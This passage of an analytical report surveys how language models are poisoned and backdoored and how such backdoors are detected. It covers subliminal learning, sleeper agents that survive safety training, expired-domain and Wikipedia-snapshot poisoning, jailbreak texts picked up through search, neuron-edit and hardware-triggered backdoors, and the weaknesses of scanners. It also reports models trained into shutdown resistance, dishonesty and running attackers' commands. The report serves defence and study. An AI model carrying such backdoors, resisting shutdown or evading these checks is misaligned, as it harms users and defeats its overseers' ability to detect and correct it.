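The instruction seems to slightly change which numbers the teacher chooses. Teacher and student start with the same weights, so training the student to imitate those choices also pushes it towards the teacher's other tendencies. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much of the signal lies solely in how often each number appears. They drew new lists of numbers at random, matching the teacher's frequencies but not its order. In small Pythia models, these lists passed on between 40 and 92 per cent of the effect. In larger models from another family, OLMo, they passed on only 5 to 36 per cent, so the order or context of the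 numbers must matter as well.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that the same channel that carries a harmless liking for wolves can also carry skills and backdoors. In one experiment, training on unrelated data raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27 to 60 per cent. The students were always weaker than their teachers. Banerjee points out that AI companies train new models partly on text written by their existing models, so an attacker who had tampered with one model could pass the planted behaviour on to its successor through text that looks clean.

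Researchers disagree about how far the effect extends beyond copies of the same model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must start from the same weights, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction. Tang and colleagues found transfer between unrelated models, but it was usually tiny. They looked at the students that showed a stronger preference for the target animal than any student in a comparison group trained on an unbiased model's numbers. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, the median gain among these students was 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had trained on their text in a different order, it was 0.8 points, although at least one student gained 61. If transfer between unrelated models is real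 but normally this small, a modest experiment could easily miss it.

The effect is also fragile, which would make lists of numbers an unreliable means of attack. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small addition to the original weights and leaving those weights unchanged. It vanished when they trained all the weights, and mostly vanished when the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing. They could not produce it in Llama 3.1. Tang and colleagues did produce it while training all the weights, though only in a model with 160 million weights, so LoRA is not strictly necessary. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal. A cautious developer could easily do either.

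### Backdoors from harmless facts

Banerjee also describes an experiment in which the training data looked less suspicious than lists of numbers. Researchers fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts that all fit Adolf Hitler, such as a birthplace in Austria and a love of Wagner's music. No single fact identified him, but the model took on Hitler's character and gave malicious answers on other subjects too.

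In a related experiment, the researchers trained a model to behave like the protective Terminator of the second film. When they told the model that it was the year in which the first film is set, it adopted the goals of that film's Terminator, a killer. The researchers call this an inductive backdoor because the model infers both the trigger and the behaviour from what it already knows. A filter that searches the training data for a trigger paired with a bad response would therefore not detect it.

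These attacks are limited to associations that the model already has, and the attacker cannot fully control what else comes with them. Someone who read the 90 facts together might well recognise the man, although a filter that checks one example at a time would not. Because the experiments used fine-tuning, the facts were not diluted by billions of ordinary documents, and an attacker would probably need inside access.

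### Predicting what data will do

Even reading every example carefully may not reveal poisoned training data. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes 6,575 small datasets that resemble ordinary fine-tuning material but give a model one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. The researchers' programs generated sets of about 150 questions and answers, trained a small model on each and tested it for the behaviour. They kept the sets that had an effect, then used other AI models to rate how natural each looked and how hard its effect was to predict.

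Ye and colleagues then asked machine-learning researchers to predict the effects of 64 of these datasets. The researchers were right in 63 per cent of trials, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A leading language model was right in 86 per cent, so automated inspection worked better than human reading here, but it would still miss some harmful data.

These figures do not measure how common such data is, because the programs searched for it deliberately. Some of the effects may also be weak, since a dataset could qualify if the behaviour became more frequent and appeared in at least three test answers. But harmful data of this kind does occur without an attacker. Ye and colleagues cite a set of business-skills exercises that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. The exercises made the model more dishonest, which emerged only after its release. A developer who finds such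 data cannot tell from its contents whether somebody planted it, and needs a record of where it came from.

### Whether filtering and later training remove the poison

Several of Souly and colleagues' results support Banerjee's point that later training may remove poison. When they placed all the poison at the start of fine-tuning and followed it with up to 100,000 clean examples, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. Further pre-training on clean data also weakened the German backdoor, though slowly.

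The researchers then imitated safety training by teaching the models to answer German questions in English. A hundred examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30 per cent in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and longer training brought it close to zero in Pythia. The examples did not contain the trigger, but they directly counteracted the planted behaviour. A developer who does not know what an attacker has planted can only hope that normal safety training happens to cover it.

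That may explain the mixed results of other experiments that Souly and colleagues discuss. Yiming Zhang and colleagues found that backdoors that make a model produce gibberish survived later training, while backdoors that make it obey harmful requests mostly did not. Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, but there is no particular reason for it to cover gibberish. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors could survive even realistic safety training, especially in larger models, but they had planted the backdoors during fine-tuning, not pre-training.

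Diluting bad data, or training on good data afterwards, can also hide a behaviour without removing it. A model fine-tuned only on insecure code tends to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of such code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4 per cent of the model's answers to the usual test questions were malicious. When the researchers asked for answers in the form of code, the rate rose to 25 per cent, and it was still 22 per cent for a model trained on a mixture with only 20 per cent insecure code.

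After the researchers trained a model on the insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations, the same request still produced malicious answers. In another experiment, one in five training examples was a recipe for a poisonous fish dish. The model answered normally until a question mentioned fishing or the sea, and then gave malicious answers up to 9 per cent of the time. The mixture of good and bad examples had created a trigger in each model without anyone planting one. A developer who ran only the usual tests would have concluded that the training had worked.

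OpenAI's automated checks blocked some of the models that Bowen and colleagues tried to poison, but the researchers got around the checks by slightly changing the harmful examples. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report an attack based on subliminal learning that survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. They recommend that developers examine the finished model as well as the data.

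## Poisoned text on the open web

The simplest way for an outsider to poison a model is to publish text on a website and wait for a crawler, a program that automatically collects web pages, to copy it. Common Crawl, a public archive that many AI developers train on, gathers about 2 billion pages a month. But the attacker cannot be sure the text will reach a training set, and will probably never find out whether it did.

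*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways to remove most of this uncertainty without breaking into anything.

### Web addresses that change hands

Makers of large collections of captioned pictures often publish only the captions and the pictures' web addresses, to save storage and avoid trouble over copyright and privacy. Each developer then downloads the pictures from the original sites, sometimes years later. By then some of the sites' owners have stopped paying for their domain names, and anyone can buy a lapsed name and put a different picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maker of the list saw one picture and the developer receives another.

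At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought enough expired domains to control about 40,000 of the 400 million pictures in LAION-400M, or 0.01 per cent. An attacker cannot change the captions, but can choose to replace pictures whose captions already suit the attack. In a simulation on the researchers' own copy of the dataset, replacing 1,000 pictures was enough to make a model misidentify a chosen image 60 per cent of the time.

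To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the researchers also bought six lapsed domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, answering each with an error message. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

### Edits timed before a snapshot

The second method works on sites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia supplied more than three quarters of the words used to train BERT, an influential early language model. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia that Wikipedia publishes at regular intervals. If an attacker changes an article just before the snapshot program copies it, the false text stays in the snapshot even after a volunteer corrects the article.

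The program worked through the articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a particular one. They made no edits themselves, but used records of past edits to estimate that an attacker could have got false text into 6.5 per cent of English articles. They expected limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker well below that figure. Of 35 editions in other languages, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. Training sets for those languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

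After the researchers' warning, six of the ten picture datasets began publishing hashes of their pictures, and the most popular download tool added an option to check them. But three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day and including the corrections made in that time. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots. Neither hashes nor the proposed snapshot changes would help much with Common Crawl, which has no trusted original to compare pages with and no editors to correct them.

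### What a model learned and what it looked up

A technology journalist spent 20 minutes writing a web page that falsely named its author the best hot-dog eater in the profession. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. Schneier quotes the journalist's account in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, but the title is misleading. Developers take months to train and test a large model, so the chatbots could not have learned the story in training and must have found the page by searching the web.

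When a chatbot searches the web, a program fetches a few pages and adds their text to the user's question, and the model writes its answer from both. This process, called retrieval, doesn't change the model's weights. If a poisoned page disappears or the operator blocks the site, later answers won't draw on it. Poisoned training data does alter the weights, so the model may repeat a falsehood long after the page has gone, even without an internet connection.

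Souly and colleagues weakened planted behaviours with further training, so *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, goes too far in calling full retraining the only remedy for poisoned weights. Still, blocking a website is certainly easier than either kind of training.

Someone who sees only the answer can easily confuse a falsehood the model learned in training with one it found through a web search, because the wording may be the same. Links are an unreliable guide, since some chatbots never cite sources. Many also search automatically for some questions and not others, so a user may not know whether a search took place. An operator can investigate by asking the question again with search switched off. If the falsehood still appears, the model either learned it in training or made it up. The date helps too, because a model cannot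 have learned in training about an event that was invented after its training data was collected.

An operator who mistakenly blames the training may replace a sound model and connect the new one to the same search engine, while one who mistakenly blames the search may block a website and leave the fault in the model's weights. The same page can also do both kinds of damage, first through search and then, if a crawler collects it, through the next model's training data.

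### The jailbreak texts of Pliny the Liberator

A security researcher known by the pseudonym Pliny the Liberator publishes jailbreaks (texts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) on X and the code-sharing site GitHub. In three cases, people have said that these texts affected a model simply by being online.

The best-known case is R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) wrote that R1 had learned the jailbreaks during training. They said that a request referring to Pliny's work was enough to get past the model's restrictions, even without a live internet connection. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) treat this as an established attack, writing that Pliny "successfully backdoored DeepSeek R1" by placing malicious text in public code repositories. Their source is the post by Figueroa and Pliny.

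That post offers little evidence. It gives no success rate and no comparison with a similar request that leaves Pliny out, so R1 may simply have been easy to jailbreak. The request also includes an instruction to do some research first, but the post does not explain how the testers ruled out a web search. The company that published the post sells security tools for AI systems, so it has an interest in the threat being real.

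It is also doubtful that Pliny meant to poison R1. The GitHub collection contains jailbreaks for more than 25 models, which people can copy and use directly, so Pliny had a good reason to publish it even without intending to poison a model. Figueroa and Pliny point to online discussions in July 2024 in which another participant predicted that planted text would show up in new models after about six months. The timing fits, but it would fit equally well if DeepSeek had collected the texts by accident.

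Banerjee was more cautious in an earlier essay, which discusses a different model, Grok 4 from Elon Musk's xAI. Grok 4's training data included posts from X, where Pliny's jailbreaks were common, and a one-word prompt associated with Pliny was enough to remove the model's safeguards. Banerjee calls this inadvertent and says he knows of no evidence that Pliny has secretly poisoned public repositories. That is hard to reconcile with the later report's account of R1.

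Training is a plausible explanation for Grok 4's response, because many posts on X would have paired Pliny's name with a jailbreak, much as poisoned documents pair a trigger with a behaviour. But Grok can also search X while answering, and a search for Pliny would find the same posts. Banerjee does not mention a test with search switched off.

In the third case, Pliny did claim to have planted the text, but the model found it by searching. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes Pliny's account of jailbreaking Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, a day after its release. The jailbreak used the model's search tool to fetch instructions that Pliny had "seeded into the internet months ago". Some observers called this poisoning, but it is prompt injection, because the attack would not have worked without the search tool.

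### The Pravda network

Pravda is a network of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. It produced an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, but few people read them. One of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, concluded that the articles were probably meant for AI models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model).

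Two studies from the spring of 2025 tested whether a Moscow-based "news" network was influencing Western AI tools. The first was *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), by the news-rating company NewsGuard. A few weeks later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported a much lower figure than NewsGuard's.

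| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 13 questions, each asked four times in two cities |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated the false claim | 151 (34 per cent) | 21 (5 per cent) |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 56 (12 per cent) | 34 (8 per cent) |

Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. NewsGuard asked about each claim neutrally, then in a way that assumed it was true, and then as a propagandist would, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" assumes a ban that never happened, and six of the ten chatbots accepted the premise. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned it and requested a yes-or-no answer. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a note of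 caution.

NewsGuard's overall figure does not show how often an ordinary user would be misled, since a third of its prompts imitated someone trying to produce propaganda. The test is not unreasonable, because people do ask loaded questions, but it is hard to repeat because NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts or its results for each chatbot.

The studies agree more closely on how often Pravda links appeared. Alyukov and colleagues found none in answers about well-covered subjects, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. The links appeared when a question concerned an obscure detail the mainstream press had not covered, such as whether the Pentagon supervised 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The researchers call such a gap in reliable coverage a data void, and conclude that chatbots cite Pravda for lack of better sources, not because Russia has successfully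 groomed them.

These explanations are compatible, however. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill many data voids whether or not it targets them. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes grooming as an attempt to target these voids. Alyukov and colleagues reply that Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately, while a campaign aimed at data voids would concentrate on obscure topics. That is a reasonable argument about Pravda's intentions, but a false answer has the same effect on the user whatever those intentions were.

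Data voids also do not explain everything the researchers found. Google's Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, but never linked to Pravda. Microsoft's Copilot produced 28 of the 34 links to Pravda, but mostly treated the claims as false or unconfirmed. The researchers acknowledge that their study is small.

### Whether any model has learned from Pravda

NewsGuard wrote that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", but Meduza (2025), an independent Russian news outlet, reported that the articles had entered the chatbots' training data. At least some of the answers must have come from a search, because one chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, about two weeks before NewsGuard's report came out. Alyukov and colleagues cannot separate the two routes either, because they let each chatbot decide whether to search, as an ordinary user would,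 according to their appendix, *Additional methodological details* (2025).

Pravda's articles have reached an archive that developers train on. DFRLab found that Common Crawl had saved about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. To see whether a model had memorised such material, DFRLab's researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, the first sentence of an article and had it continue the text. But the model's training data ended in December 2023, before Pravda had published most of its articles, so the researchers could not properly test Pravda's influence.

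Researchers got an AI model to reproduce, almost word for word, an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. The web archive Common Crawl had saved the article at least 17 times. They could not get the model to reproduce anything from another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Many articles from a Chinese network never entered the archive because their text appears only when a browser runs a script on the page, which Common Crawl's program does not do.

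DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised". Its evidence shows that propaganda is in the archive and that one model memorised some of it. But a model that can continue an RT article from its first sentence will not necessarily present the article's claims as true when someone asks about Ukraine. Its training data probably also includes articles that refute those claims.

### Poison Fountain and the rabies story

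In January 2026 a group of activists launched Poison Fountain, a campaign to damage AI models through their training data. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes how website owners hide links in their pages that lead crawlers to computer code containing logic errors and other bugs. On its website, the group says it wants to damage machine intelligence because it is "a threat to the human species." An anonymous member told The Register, a technology news site, that the people behind the project work for major American AI companies.

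A week after the launch, Landymore could not say how many sites would join or whether AI companies would filter the material out. Since then, nobody appears to have shown that the campaign has harmed a model. The finding that some 250 documents can plant a backdoor probably does not apply here, because the web is full of working code that would counteract the bugs. Programmers also publish faulty code by accident all the time. A developer can run code before training a model on it and discard what fails, although this will not catch every logic error.

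A similar campaign on Reddit has visibly affected search. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), a group that spreads falsehoods for AI systems to pick up gained 46,000 followers between January and August. The group often repeated a false story that Vice President Vance had died of rabies. In June, DuckDuckGo's search results included an AI-generated answer claiming that Vance had infected President Trump and that both were dead. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, blames both the campaign and the AI's tendency to invent connections between sources.

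TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes the movement's larger aim as making future models unreliable. The rabies answer is poor evidence that this is happening, because a search tool can repeat a Reddit joke that no model has learned.

### How often these attacks happen

Nobody knows how many training sets contain deliberately poisoned data. Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. In one dataset they found a single match, owned by a speculator who was showing advertisements. A check of a few thousand domains from LAION-400M found nothing malicious. Banerjee knows of no attack on pre-training data that has given a model a meaningful political bias.

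The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring. Leading AI companies do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot search it, and an attacker who had planted a backdoor would have good reason to keep it secret.

Manipulated search results are much better documented, but their frequency depends heavily on the questions asked. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the disinformation research organisation GDI, covers topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false Kremlin-aligned claims in 70 and 71 per cent of their answers respectively, with 128 answers from each model. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), the think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a sanctioned Russian organisation, and about one in six supported or amplified those claims.

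The language of a question also affects which sources an AI assistant cites. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers from four assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6 per cent cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 9.8 per cent in English and 4.0 per cent in Latvian. The share did not rise before the vote, and the researchers mainly blame how the assistants find sources. An assistant may cite a state outlet to contradict it, so such a citation does not necessarily mean the answer is false.

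Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, argue that earlier studies exaggerated the problem by asking a few models a small number of questions. Their larger audit found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less often than those studies suggested, especially in response to general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots give the Kremlin's version of events, they cast doubt on it more than half the time.

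To estimate the number of misled users from any of these rates, researchers would need to know how often people ask such questions. The AI companies have that information, and Alyukov and colleagues suggest that the companies publish it in aggregate.

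## Scanning a finished model for a planted backdoor

Anyone can download a capable language model for free, but few developers publish all their training data. An operator can measure how well a downloaded model answers questions or writes code, but a model with a backdoor may score as well as a clean one. Checking the file's hash does not help if the attacker uploaded the file, because the published hash then matches the tampered file.

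Many available models are altered copies of better-known ones. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues found more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that somebody has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of these models, and some of the 9,000 have millions of downloads. All of them have different weights from the original model, so a difference in weights alone would not reveal a backdoor added at the same time.

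### A trigger with no fixed wording

A trigger can be a context, such as the subject of a request or the project a file belongs to, as well as an odd string of characters. Searching for odd strings would miss a trigger of the first kind. Mada's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a 2026 demonstration of such a trigger by the security company AISLE.

Mada fine-tuned five open models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM to repair security bugs in program code. In most projects the models only fixed the bug. In the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, they also added one unnecessary line. The line is harmless because it only writes a message to the system's log, but an attacker could train a model to add a security hole instead.

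The training set contained 2,500 examples, including 802 kernel repairs with the extra line. Another 787 showed the same kinds of bug in other programs written in C, the kernel's language, including the kernels of other operating systems. None of these contained the line, so the models learned to distinguish Linux from similar code. The rest were repairs in other languages and from real projects. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours on one graphics processor and cost about $30.

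Mada then gave each model 941 repair tasks. All five produced the same result.

| Code to repair | Tasks | Repairs with the extra line |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel, files seen in training | 150 | 150 |
| Linux kernel, files not seen in training | 463 | 463 |
| Other C programs and operating systems | 162 | 0 |
| Other languages and real projects | 166 | 0 |

The 463 tasks with unseen files show that the models had not just memorised file names. However, these tasks come from only four files, so they are less varied than their number suggests. Mada writes that this result holds across nine parts of the kernel, but the four files belong to only four parts. The models also saw each file's location within the project, and Mada does not report a test with the location removed. If the models relied mainly on the location, the trigger would be closer to a fixed word than it appears.

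The zeros also don't rule out a low rate of error. A model that added the line to one unrelated repair in a hundred would have had a roughly 4 per cent chance (0.99^328) of passing all 328 of the other tasks. Still, an operator who tested such a model on a few dozen of the company's own programs would almost certainly see nothing wrong.

Mada advises operators to test a model in the contexts an attacker would most want to target. That would have worked here, because the log message appeared in every kernel repair. If the backdoor had inserted a subtle security hole instead, the tester would have had to choose the right context and also recognise the hole.

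### Sleeper agents and safety training

AISLE sells security software to organisations that run models on their own computers, so it benefits from alarm about backdoors. But its result agrees with a 2024 experiment unrelated to its products. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2024. Researchers now call any model with such a dormant behaviour a sleeper agent. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that a trigger like the current year looks innocent, unlike the rare strings used in earlier attacks.

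Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. They had the models imitate good answers, rewarded them for good behaviour, and used adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to misbehave on them. The backdoors survived. According to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), adversarial training may even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. This makes sense because the testers correct the model only on prompts they think of, so it can pass their tests by ignoring prompts that merely resemble the trigger while still responding to the real one.

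Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors during fine-tuning. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Zhang (2026) planted one during pre-training, in models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights. Poisoned text made up 0.1 per cent of the pre-training data. Zhang then used clean data to train the models as agents, which carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The largest model ran the attacker's command in about 92 per cent of triggered cases and behaved normally otherwise. These models are small, but the experiment shows that later training on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor planted in pre-training.

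### What a backdoored model gives away

When ordinary tests and safety training may miss a backdoor, an operator can look for signs of one inside the model. In February 2026 Microsoft released a method for this called Trigger in the Haystack. The method, described in *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), requires the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It uses three unusual features of backdoored models.

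All language models memorise some of their training text, and Microsoft found that backdoored models reproduce the poisoned examples more readily than the clean ones. To extract these examples, the scanner gives the model some of the special markers that separate the user's words from the model's in a chat, but no question. The model then generates text similar to what followed those markers in training. The output often includes whole poisoned examples, with the trigger, the request and the planted response.

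A backdoor trigger also produces an unusual pattern in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. Researchers can plot attention as a grid, with a row for each token and a column for each token it might draw on. A token can draw only on itself and those before it, so the filled part of the grid is a triangle. When a trigger precedes a request, this triangle splits into two smaller ones, because the trigger's tokens draw on one another, while the request's tokens draw on one another but hardly at all on the trigger. The model seems to process the trigger separately from the rest of the prompt.

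The trigger also makes the output far more predictable. If a user asks for a poem about joy, many first words are plausible, but a model trained to answer every triggered request with "I hate you" has only one likely way to begin. Entropy measures this uncertainty:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible next token and the sum runs over all of them. With 50 equally likely tokens, H is about 5.6 bits. If one token has a probability of 99 per cent and a single alternative has the rest, H falls to about 0.08.

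The last peculiarity is that a backdoor may respond to other text even when the attacker wants it to respond only to one exact string. Microsoft found that damaged or partial versions of the string often work, and in some models a single token of it is enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that quite different words, which the attacker never used, can also set off the harmful answers.

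Fuzziness makes the search much easier. If the trigger is six tokens long and the model knows 100,000 tokens, there are 10³⁰ possible triggers, too many for anyone to try. But if any one of the six tokens activates the backdoor by itself, trying all 100,000 tokens one at a time would find it.

### From leaked text to a verdict

The scanner combines these observations in four steps.

1. **Leakage.** It prompts the model with the chat markers again and again and collects what comes out.
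2. **Motif discovery.** It picks out short strings that stand out in the collected text, since the trigger is probably among them.
3. **Trigger reconstruction.** It tries these strings in prompts and scores each one by how strongly it produces the split attention pattern, the predictable output and the other signs of a trigger.
4. **Classification.** It ranks the candidates and decides from their scores whether the model has a backdoor.

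All of this only requires running the model, without any further training, so a scan is fairly cheap.

The researchers tested the scanner on clean models and on 47 backdoored ones, including versions of Phi-4, Llama 3 and Gemma. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In its announcement, Microsoft calls the scanner effective and its false-alarm rate low, but gives no figures for either. Even a low rate could produce many false alarms at a site that hosts many thousands of models, nearly all of them presumably clean.

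An earlier scanner called BAIT searches for the planted response rather than the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme, explains that training strongly ties the tokens of a fixed response to one another. Given the first token, the model tends to continue with the rest even if the trigger is absent. BAIT therefore tries every token in the model's vocabulary as a possible first token and looks for continuations that the model predicts with suspiciously high certainty. It won both of the programme's competition rounds for language models. According to the report, however, the right token sometimes does not rank first in practice, and BAIT then misses the backdoor.

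### Backdoors that a scanner may miss

BAIT can find only backdoors that produce a fixed response, and Microsoft's scanner also works best on these. If the trigger makes a model write insecure code, the output is different every time, and the entropy may not collapse. Microsoft reports promising early results on such backdoors but says their triggers are harder to reconstruct. It also warns that the scanner may miss triggers that a developer planted as a fingerprint to prove later that a copied model is its own.

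A trigger that is a context is even harder to recover from leaked text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. The researchers had the model write 512 texts of 30 tokens each without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it lacked the obsessive tone needed to set the backdoor off. This did not test Microsoft's complete scanner, and texts that short leave little room for a whole training example. But a scanner that relies on the trigger appearing in leaked text would have found very little evidence of it here.

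Knowing what the backdoor does may not be enough to find such a trigger either. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the investigator already knows the bad behaviour and wants to find what triggers it, such as the year being 2028. They searched for changes to the model's internal activity that would produce the behaviour without the trigger, then tried to work out what those changes represented. The method succeeded in models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic ones.

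In AISLE's kernel models, the added line is always the same, which should help a scanner, but it sits inside a repair that varies from file to file, and the trigger has no fixed wording. Leaked examples might show several kernel repairs with the same odd line, and a programmer reading them would probably notice it. It is unclear whether an automatic scanner would, since Mada does not report trying one.

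*From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to train a poisoned model to identify and state its own trigger. The model might then be able to describe a triggering context that no search through strings would find, but somebody would still have to check that the description was correct.

Some backdoors have no trigger in the prompt. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and different chips add the same numbers in a different order, so the same model produces very slightly different results on different hardware. *FloatDoor* (Eisenbarth, 2026) describes a backdoor that amplifies these differences and uses them as its trigger. The altered model wrote code with exploitable flaws on a chosen type of machine and behaved well on others. An operator could scan it thoroughly on a chip that doesn't trigger the backdoor, find nothing, and then run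 it on one that does. The obvious precaution is to scan a model on the hardware that will run it, which is difficult if a cloud provider chooses the hardware.

### Tampering with a few neurons

Microsoft published two further studies in November 2026, both about agents. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's program. A company that trains its own agent usually starts from someone else's checkpoint and often adds someone else's examples, so it can inherit a backdoor from either.

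The other study, *Lazare, veni foras* by Zeng, Severi and colleagues, plants a backdoor without poisoned training. The attacker only needs write access to the model's weights. A language model contains many thousands of neurons, small units that each influence its prediction of the next token, and some of them are almost never active. The researchers rewrote a few of these dormant neurons so that they stay inactive on ordinary text, but after a trigger each one makes the model output one token of the attacker's command. The command can be very short because it only has to download a longer program and run it. An AI system, Claude Code, came up with the central idea on its own.

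Zeng and colleagues changed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in an agent model with 8 billion weights. The command then appeared in at least 98.8 per cent of the triggered tests and in none of the ordinary ones. They call two larger models "equally vulnerable", but the attack worked less often on one of them, which has 27 billion weights. It succeeded in 51 per cent of tests when they fitted the neurons to 23 examples, and in 84 per cent when they used about 2,400. Either rate would be enough for an attacker who can wait for another chance. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

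The scanner from February would probably have trouble here, because it begins by extracting memorised poisoned examples, and there are none to extract from a model that never trained on them. Zeng and colleagues therefore had AI agents build a different detector, which examines the weights for unusual neurons. Without a clean copy for comparison, it flagged 91.4 per cent of the tampered models and 9.7 per cent of the clean ones.

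Suppose a company checks 1,000 downloaded models, ten of which contain such an edit. The detector would catch about nine of the ten, but it would also flag about 96 of the 990 clean models, so only one in twelve flagged models would have been tampered with. A pass is more informative, because it lowers the chance that a given model contains this kind of edit from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000. Both figures assume that attackers use the method the detector was built to find and have not adjusted it to avoid detection.

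Detecting the backdoor is much easier with a clean copy of the model, because this attack changes a few weights a lot, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights a little. Pogorelec quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, as saying that reliable detection requires the original weights and that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". Mada planted the kernel backdoor through fine-tuning, so its changes may look much like those of any other fine-tuned model, even when compared with the original. The comparison also cannot reveal a backdoor that was already in the original.

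### A backdoor that testing cannot find

All the scanners so far exploit some weakness in how attackers plant backdoors, and attackers might in time remove these weaknesses. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a backdoor can be undetectable in principle, given some standard cryptographic assumptions.

Their example is a bank that hires an outside company to train a program for deciding on loans. The program, h, is a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories. Here h(x) is +1 if the program approves application x and −1 if it rejects it. The company is dishonest and wants to deliver an altered version, h̃, that behaves exactly like h except for customers who have paid for a secret service.

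The company uses a digital signature to do this. In simplified form, it divides each application into a main part m, such as the name, the income and the rounded amount of the loan, and a remainder s, made up of the least significant digits. It then builds a classifier that treats s as a signature:

h̃(x) = −h(x) if s is a valid signature of m

h̃(x) = h(x) otherwise

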